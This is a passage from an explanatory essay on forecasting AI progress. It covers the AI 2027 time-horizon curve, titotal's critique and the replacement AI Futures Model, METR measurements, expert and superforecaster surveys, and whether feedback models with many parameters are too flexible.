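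The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, if the first doubling takes five months.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 months | 31 months |
| 0.9 seconds | 97 months | 43 months |

On the accelerating curve, starting with a horizon a thousand times shorter delays the result by only a year.

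### Titotal's critique and the new model

A physicist writing as titotal made this a central point of a long critique published in June 2025. The forecast date depended so heavily on the choice of curve that the current time horizon hardly affected it, even though the forecast appeared to be based on METR's measurements. Titotal found little justification for the 10% and showed that several other curves fitted the past data about as well.

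Titotal also examined the code. The model added a speed-up from AI-assisted research on top of the accelerating curve, and when titotal ran it backwards, it didn't match the time horizons of earlier AI systems. Members of the team had publicly shared a chart showing a curve that the model didn't produce.

The team accepted several of these criticisms and corrected parts of the model, but still expected time horizons to accelerate. It argued that an AI system able to do everything people can do would have no maximum task length, so if such a system ever exists, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. It also argued that people who can manage a one-year project need few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier than early ones.

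These are good reasons to consider an accelerating curve, but they don't support a particular rate, so an infinite horizon could arrive in 2028 or 2060. Titotal also doubted that people should base important decisions on such an uncertain model. The team replied that people have to plan for the future somehow, and those who ignore explicit models rely on guesses that are harder to criticise.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, released a replacement called the AI Futures Model. Its main inputs are computing power, human researchers and AI labour. It separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing useful experiments. Better AI improves both, which leads to better algorithms and still better AI. A shortage of chips for experiments slows this loop, so progress would be limited even with an unlimited supply of AI programmers.

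The new model predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. The model still needs assumptions about how the time horizon will grow and how long a time horizon AI needs to do all the coding. Because of such gaps, the forecasters publish personal estimates beside the model's results. This is honest, but it makes it hard to tell whether a forecast succeeded or failed because of the model or their judgement.

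### How AI 2027 has fared

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, but measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 75% that August.

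The scenario reaches full coding automation 23 months after its publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months, until about March 2028. A one-year delay would be a modest error for such an unusual forecast, but the predictions for the first nine months mostly test the trend before the feedback loop becomes strong, and the disputed part of the scenario comes later.

The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. In April 2026 they shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Kokotajlo moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. These dates are very uncertain, since a few months of new data can change them by more than a year.

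METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a rough test of the multiplier. It implies that AI has sped up overall progress at the company by a factor of about 1.8. If algorithms normally provide half of progress, the multiplier is about 2.6, compared with the scenario's 2 for the end of 2026. METR's plausible range corresponds to multipliers from about 1.5 to 4.2.

This is some evidence for *AI 2027*'s forecast, but it concerns one company and tasks that are easy to check. We also can't infer from a multiplier of 2 or 3 whether it will reach 50 a year later.

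### Trend lines and expert panels

Forecasters who distrust feedback models usually extend a trend or ask experts. Neither method requires estimating a feedback loop, but both have produced large errors.

A forecaster who extended METR's time horizons from Claude Opus 4.5 would have expected Claude Mythos Preview to reach 7.6 hours if the horizon doubled every seven months, or about 10.5 hours if it doubled every four. METR estimated at least 16 hours. The margins of error are wide, but the forecast depends a lot on which years of data the forecaster uses to fit the trend.

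*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses both kinds of forecast. It cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. It also calculates that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if the returns to research stayed at their estimated historical levels and no other bottleneck appeared. The first forecast could be right even if the second is wrong.

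In a small 2025 pilot study, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The experts gave a 20% chance and the superforecasters gave 8%. METR's later assessment of Anthropic makes 8% look low, but the deadline is still years away.

Forecasting panels have underestimated AI progress before. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. One unlikely outcome doesn't prove that a forecast was wrong, but the same groups also underestimated progress on other benchmarks.

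Survey answers can change greatly with the wording of a question. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022. The researchers probably didn't have a consistent picture of how progress would unfold, which an explicit model would have required.

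### Are feedback models too flexible?

The most common complaint about feedback models is that they have too many free parameters. With dozens of guesses, a modeller can get almost any date, and small changes can reverse the conclusion. Critics of *The Limits to Growth* made much the same point. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, changing a single assumption moves the result across the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

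Removing parameters doesn't solve this. Von Foerster's formula had only three, with small statistical errors, but it failed completely because it left out the reasons people have children. Davidson's 66 parameters at least show where he could be wrong. A modeller can reduce the danger of fitting parameters to current opinion by fixing the assumptions in advance and publishing the results even if they look strange.

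The choice of curve is harder to defend. In the usual growth equation, any acceleration leads to infinity, and on the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* the starting point hardly matters. Varying the parameters can't reveal this problem if every test uses the same equation. Forecasters should compare several equations that fit the past equally well and give little weight to results that appear in only one of them.

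Many supposed constants also change. Forethought cites estimates of the doubling time of AI training efficiency that range from 25 days for the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition. Even for one kind of AI, the returns to research may fall as the easy ideas run out. In Tiroler Tageszeitung, the economist Javier Birchenall gives an extreme example of assuming a constant rate. If the world's population shrank at Japan's current rate, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. He warns that today's rapid progress in AI could likewise be real and important without accelerating forever.

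A forecaster who extends a trend line by expecting algorithms to keep improving at the same rate also makes an assumption about the research loop. In Jones's equation, efficiency keeps growing at a constant exponential rate only if the exponential growth rate of research effort is β/λ times that of efficiency.

For efficiency to triple every year when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, research effort has to grow 2.5-fold a year. If the number of researchers grows only 1.3-fold a year, each has to become about 1.9 times as productive every year, or about seven times as productive after three years.

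If that extra productivity has to come from AI, extending the trend for three years means predicting a sevenfold uplift, even if the forecaster doesn't mention AI research. Progress would fall below the trend with less uplift and rise above it with more.
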